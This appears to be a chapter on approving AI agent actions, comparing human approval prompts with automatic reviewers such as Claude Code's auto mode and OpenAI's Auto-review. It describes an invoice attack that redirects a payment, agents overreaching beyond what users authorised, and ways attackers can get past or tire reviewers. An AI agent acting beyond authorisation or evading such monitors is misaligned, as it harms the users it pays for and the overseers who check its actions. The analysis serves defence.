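A prompt that looks harmless can make the company less safe. Suppose the bookkeeper gets ten prompts a day about $8,000 payments, and errors cause an expected loss of $40 per payment, or $400 in total. If one extra prompt about saving a draft reduces the chance of noticing an error from 13.6% to 13.5%, the ten payment prompts prevent 40 cents less in expected losses. That is nearly twelve times the 3.4 cents that a prompt about a $50 loss is expected to save, even before counting the bookkeeper's time. The drop of 0.1 percentage points is invented for illustration.

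An extra prompt is thus worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs both the effort of answering it and the resulting loss in value of the other prompts. A company can judge this without a formula by looking at which prompts people always approve. If nobody has refused a kind of prompt in a year and a mistake would be easy to reverse, the company should probably remove it. If a mistake would be serious, a year of approvals may only mean that people have stopped checking, and the prompt needs to show more useful information.

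### An altered bank account number

Suppose the attacker changes only the bank account number on the supplier's invoice page. The page contains no instructions to the agent, so a prompt-injection filter has nothing to find. The bank offers only an ordinary login, which can't restrict whom the agent pays.

Suppose an agent works in a virtual machine, can't open the payroll folder and may contact only the invoice site and the bank. It reads an invoice that lists an attacker's account number, enters that number and prepares one payment of 4,200 euros, the amount on the order. Every step stays within the technical limits, and the number passes any format check because the account exists.

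The agent then asks, "Pay 4,200 euros to your supplier for this month's invoice?" The bookkeeper is expecting the invoice and the amount is right, so the obvious answer is yes. Adding the account number to the prompt would help little, because hardly anyone remembers a supplier's number. Comparing it with the number the company used last time reveals the fraud.

A useful prompt would show these details:

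- the payee's name, the account number and the amount, taken from the payment that the bank is about to receive
- the account number in the company's own records, with any difference highlighted
- the amount on the original order
- the page from which the agent took the new account number
- a statement that the company may not get the money back

The software that enforces the gate should write this prompt, because a compromised agent could misdescribe the payment. It should also cancel the approval if any details change afterwards.

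A program can compare two account numbers more reliably than a person can, so the bookkeeper needn't read both every month. If the numbers match, the prompt can show that. If they differ, the program should hold the payment, and the bookkeeper should phone the supplier on a number from an old record, because the attacker could also have changed any phone number on the invoice page.

If the bank lets the company restrict payments to registered payees, that restriction would block a payment to the altered account number. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and the bookkeeper would then get a request to register a new account. An attacker would also claim that the supplier had changed banks, so the phone call is still necessary.

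The comparison also depends on the company's records being correct. If the agent can edit them, an attacker might have it replace the stored account number during one task and make the payment during another, when the two numbers would match. Changing a supplier's stored details therefore needs separate approval, even though it moves no money and takes seconds to reverse. It resembles widening the agent's permissions, because it lets a later payment pass a check that should have stopped it.

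### Approving a plan instead of single actions

A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts, which replaces many small questions with one. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, describe a system that does this for agents that work by screenshot:

1. The user describes the task, and a planning model writes a list of steps.
2. The user can edit the steps or ask for another version. Approving a version locks it.
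3. A separate component turns each step into clicks and keystrokes in a virtual machine, while the user watches the screen.
4. If the agent goes wrong, the user can type a correction, edit the remaining steps or mark the right place on a screenshot. The planner proposes a change, and the user compares it with the current plan before approving it.
5. If the agent repeats its actions while the screen barely changes, Plover marks the step as failed and proposes a way to recover.

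Plover applies changes only to steps that the agent has not yet completed. This preserves work that went well. It also helps with payments, because a correction that restarted the whole task might pay the same invoice twice.

Venkatesan and colleagues ran Plover on 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Without help, it completed 12 and failed wholly or partly on the other 26. The paper's first author then intervened while Plover retried those 26, and it completed 17, partly completed 6 and failed 3. Each task took about two interventions on average, and most interventions took less than half a minute.

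These results suggest that a little help at the right moment can rescue many failed tasks. But the researchers didn't rerun the 26 tasks without help, so some might have succeeded anyway. The person helping was also an expert who had helped build the system, and the researchers treat the result as an upper limit on what users could achieve. Because the test relied on an expert and included no attacks, it doesn't show whether an ordinary user would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

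A small earlier study gives some reason for doubt. Six people with experience of agents or similar automation tools used a prototype for 30 to 60 minutes each. They struggled to understand the proposed plans before the agent started, and most found it hard to judge whether the agent was making progress. All six found marking a screenshot more precise than words for pointing out the right place, but several were unsure how their marks would affect the plan.

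A reviewer who checks only whether each step of a plan makes sense could also approve a plan with an important step missing. The researchers recorded 25 sequences of actions in a browser and in LibreOffice, had a model describe each as a task, and had Plover plan that task. The plans scored 0.97 out of 1 for whether an agent could carry out their steps, but only 0.62 for covering the phases of the original sequences and 0.41 for matching their order. Some of the differences may reflect equally good ways to do the task.

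Plan approval helps the bookkeeper catch steps that don't belong, such as "Open the payroll folder" in a plan to pay an invoice. But "Enter the account number from the invoice" looks the same whether the number belongs to the supplier or to the attacker, and the plan can't include the number because the agent hasn't opened the page yet. The payment still needs separate approval at the end, when the prompt can show the actual number.

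As with CaMeL-NOVA, approving a plan doesn't guarantee that each click will hit the intended button. Venkatesan and colleagues add that a visible plan could make users too ready to accept the agent's progress when the system appears confident.

### Using one approval for later actions

Many products let users approve an action once and then stop asking about similar ones. NVIDIA recommends requiring approval every time for actions that would break a sandbox's limits, such as opening a network connection. It warns that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control."

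Suppose the bookkeeper approves a payment of 4,200 euros to a known supplier and ticks "Always allow payments on this site". The bookkeeper checked only that payment, but the approval also covers any payment that an injection triggers on the site next week. In the decision rule, *d* is zero for all those later payments because nobody checks them.

NVIDIA recommends narrow allowlists for predictable cases so that these prompts don't become routine. An allowlist also gives standing permission, but an administrator writes it with future uses in mind, whereas a user who clicks "Always allow" is usually thinking only about the action on the screen.

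A standing approval can be reasonable if it specifies the details that make an action safe. For example, the bookkeeper could allow one payment a month to a supplier's registered account, up to 4,200 euros, until the end of the year. The agent would have to ask about a second payment in the same month, a larger amount or a new account number.

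## How well people and automatic reviewers catch dangerous actions

How well an approval prompt works depends on *d*, the chance that the person answering it notices a wrong action. The decision rule uses 13.6% for *d*, a figure from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the default for most individual Claude Code users.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

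Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

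| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode rejected would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. A person answering routine prompts therefore added very little protection, because that person mostly missed the same commands as auto mode.

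Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates for testers come from different people. People who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would make fatigue look worse than it is.

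Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate doesn't show that they are careless, because at least 97% of the requests may have been harmless. The experiment is better evidence because every tester should have refused the planted command.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. Closer examination is probably part of the reason, but a programmer may also reject a safe plan because they want the program built another way. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous step in a plan.

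### How far the 13.6% figure applies

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify changing that product. The study's design raises larger doubts than its sample size, which is large enough that chance alone would move the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Someone guarding their own company's data might read more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation could have made the testers more careful, or less careful if they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

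The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that blocked every action would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. Anthropic found a low false-alarm rate for auto mode on other data, but this experiment doesn't show how many of the testers' legitimate commands auto mode would have stopped.

Recognising a dangerous typed command also takes different skills from checking a payment. A bookkeeper might spot an unfamiliar supplier immediately but not know what a line of code does. However, a changed account number looks less alarming than a command to delete a disk. The 13.6% figure therefore gives reasonable grounds for caution about routine prompts, but it isn't an estimate of how often a bookkeeper would stop a fraudulent payment.

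### People supervising agents in other studies

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends judging human oversight by whether people detect problems and recover from them, not by whether the product has an approval button. Several groups that have no reviewer of their own to promote have tried to measure this.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on websites with dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box. Participants either worked alone or supervised a browser agent. When supervising, they avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of dark pattern more often than when alone, 4 equally often and 2 less often. For instance, they avoided bad default settings 33.3% of the time alone and 80% when supervising. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which matches its results only if the 4 ties are included.

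They often did so by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, without working out what the trick was. A person can therefore interrupt an attack without understanding it. But supervisors concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They reported no dark pattern in 66% of responses, compared with 59% when working alone. The study is small, so the percentages are rough.

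*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that gave people a plan to approve, but these strategies didn't improve people's success in stopping such an action to the same extent once it was visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed.

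Better records of the agent's actions may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies on checking what a computer-use agent had done. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged such a display by whether its staff liked it would probably overrate it.

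In the largest independent study, *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each to do with agents that the researchers had already compromised. One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions to the agent. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack.

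| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted suspicious output | 25.0% |

Even with the interrupting alert, three-quarters of participants noticed nothing. The effect of each warning is uncertain, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its methods but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results. Participants also weren't approving individual actions, so they were more like the bookkeeper reading "Invoice paid" than the bookkeeper answering a prompt about a payment. Some attacks were also hard to see. In one, an email agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence.

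Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their performance. About three-quarters had felt sure beforehand that they could spot problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

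Participants who fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it averaged 5.8. Some of the extra time was spent on the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that a slower check would have found more. A recent failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a task without defects came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

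These results make it hard to attribute Anthropic's low figure to its interest in the outcome. But people caught 39% of subtle defects when they had time and a list of requirements, compared with 13.6% of obvious dangers in a stream of prompts. Although the tasks are too different to compare directly, the gap suggests that the way a product asks people for a decision considerably affects how many problems they catch.

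### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the reviewer's design. An action passes through it as follows:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and any narrow commands the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can normally inspect and reverse them.
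3. A model checks everything else, including typed commands and requests to websites. Its first check is a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first check objects, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

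The model has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data and weakening security settings, and a short list of exceptions. It also has to decide whether the user authorised the action itself, not just a goal that the action would serve. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

Anthropic has since added absolute refusals, which it calls hard denies. Under these rules, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denies. A model still has to classify an action as forbidden, so a hard deny is less reliable than a network rule that blocks the connection.

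The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. A compromised agent therefore can't argue for its action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer also judged overreaching actions better without this material. A separate probe warns the agent about hostile instructions in what it reads.

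The drawback is that the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent enters an account number that the bookkeeper never mentioned, the reviewer can't check it against the invoice page or tell whether the agent invented it.

This design suits typed commands, which show what they will do. A reviewer built this way for a computer-use agent wouldn't see screenshots, because they are content the agent has read. It would receive only the user's request and the position of each click, which isn't enough to judge what the click does. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but its published figures comparing the reviewer with people are for Claude Code.

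If the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, or stops if no user is available. Repeated blocks may mean that the reviewer has misunderstood a legitimate task, which a person can resolve. But they may also mean that an attacker controls the agent, and in Anthropic's own experiment, people were much easier to get past than the reviewer. Claude Code should therefore show the user a clear warning and a list of the blocked actions when it makes the switch.

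An attacker could also deliberately tire the reviewer by flooding them with requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention mathematically as a limited resource and concludes that a good guard has to limit how much it passes on to the reviewer.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, Codex can act freely inside its sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews any request to go outside. In the internal snapshot mentioned earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

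OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer usually sees the agent's messages, actions and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything. This access should help it establish where an account number came from, for example, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that may have hijacked the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

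| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions that fixed rules don't already allow | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set permissions |
| What it reads | User's messages and agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool results |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
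| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| What happens at the limit | A person approves each action | The current turn stops |

The error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Both companies have also changed their reviewers since these measurements.

OpenAI's approach in the last row is better if the agent is compromised, because stopping leaves an attacker no easier reviewer to try. A user can still allow a retry of one denied action, but the approval covers only that exact action, and Auto-review checks it again.

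Auto-review can decide whether Codex may open a new website, but Codex must still ask the user before operating a desktop app. That permission covers the whole app, so neither the user nor auto-review necessarily checks the clicks that follow.

### Which actions the reviewers miss

The 17% in the table is the worst result for auto mode in Anthropic's March post, which calls it "the honest number". It means that auto mode let through about 9 of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed.

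In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, because the user had said something related or had approved a similar action before. If the bookkeeper writes "sort out this supplier's account", a reviewer could treat that as consent to replace the stored bank details. A narrower request leaves less room for this mistake.

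Anthropic could have missed fewer overreaching actions by accepting more interruptions. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions. Adding the second check raised the misses to 17% and cut the false alarms to 0.4%, or from 85 needless blocks per 1,000 legitimate actions to 4. Using both checks makes sense for a programmer's routine commands. A company that makes ten payments a day could tolerate the first check alone, since it would wrongly hold about one payment a day at that rate.

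Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer against the attacks it had missed, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a destination is public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had already seen. On a set that Apollo withheld, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 8%, close to the overall 7%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks, at least the kind Apollo writes. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, where few actions are malicious.

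Results for OpenAI's reviewer also depend on the kind of attack. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say most of the extra misses were not serious, though this was often their own judgement. That may be right, but an attacker who altered a supplier's account number would also be making only a small change to data.

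### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted attacks don't measure how often an agent does harm in ordinary work. Anthropic therefore examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

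Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference between them doesn't directly measure safety. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total in auto mode and 381 in manual mode, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the gap would come entirely from how many harmless sessions the systems flagged. These totals are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real ones.

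Users also choose their mode, which can bias the comparison. A programmer who normally uses auto mode may switch to manual approval before touching a live database, where a mistake does more damage. Manual approval would then look worse because people use it for riskier work. The bias could also favor manual approval, since auto mode sessions last longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

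Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, so a quirk of the grading scale probably doesn't explain it, but either kind of selection still could. A better test would assign users to a mode at random and count incidents of serious harm per 1,000 sessions or per 1,000 hours of work. Without such a test, the figures are only weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

### Whether a reviewer can replace a person

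The argument for replacing human approval with an automatic reviewer is that few users study every prompt. Many approve by habit, and others have turned the checks off or written rules that allow almost anything. An automatic reviewer that misses one dangerous action in six is much better than no check, and it works as well on the two-hundredth action as on the first. It can also review actions in tasks that run overnight.

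Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each prompt carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes systems. The average tester in its experiment is the wrong standard for judging a finance manager who approves three payments a day and sees the old and new account numbers side by side.

People can also know things that aren't in the session. The bookkeeper may remember that the supplier never sends invoices in August, or can phone to ask. If the request, amount and action are consistent, a model has no basis for flagging the action.

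Using the same automatic reviewer for many users creates another risk. Human approvers differ in what they overlook, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past an automatic reviewer may be able to use it against every company with that reviewer until the developer fixes the flaw. The developer can fix it for everyone at once, which isn't possible with human approvers.

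Supporters of human oversight would add that approving prompts is only a small part of oversight, and that a reviewer model replaces none of the rest. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people will always have to oversee agents because failure is a normal part of how agents work, but that people can do so only if developers deliberately build the means.

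Companies that use auto mode still leave some decisions to people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a platform engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on live systems. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, but the exceptions are believable because they don't make it look better. They also match two of the reasons given earlier for asking a person, which are effects on others and irreversible damage.

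Dividing approvals between an automatic reviewer and a person is better than relying on either alone. The evidence for automatic review is strongest for frequent, routine actions, where people do worst. If the reviewer handles those, the person has only a few decisions left and can give each more attention. The weak point is that somebody has to define which actions always go to a person. A fixed rule should do this where possible, so that a payment to a new account reaches the bookkeeper even when the reviewer doesn't flag it.

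### Why both still need a hard limit on access

If an attacker fully controls an agent and tries one forbidden action after another, a reviewer that misses 7% of them has about a 20% chance of letting through at least one of the first three (1 − 0.93³), assuming the attempts are independent. At a miss rate of 17%, the chance is about 43%. The limit of three blocks in a row keeps these figures from rising further, but they are already too high for an action that could empty a bank account. Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer that blocks an upload once will probably block it again, so an attacker would do better to vary the method than to repeat it.

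In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked about 5% of the commands that auto mode had missed. At that rate, adding a person as the final check would lower a 20% risk only to about 19%. A well-designed payment prompt should do better, but nobody has measured how much better against an attacker who tries to make the payment look normal.

A hard limit can stop an attack that no reviewer recognises. An agent without access to the payroll folder can't send the files, even if a reviewer approves the action. The limit may have a flaw, as the escapes described earlier show, but an attacker then has to find it instead of waiting for an inattentive approver.

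Hard limits also make the reviewers' work easier. If a company's reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, for example by adding one folder that the agent regularly needs, instead of having the reviewer approve the same thing indefinitely. It warns against broad exceptions, because an action that the rules already allow never reaches the reviewer. For the bookkeeper, an environment that contains only the invoice and the supplier's past records would remove most of the questions an agent might ask. The bookkeeper would still have to review the payment, but without having answered dozens of other prompts first.
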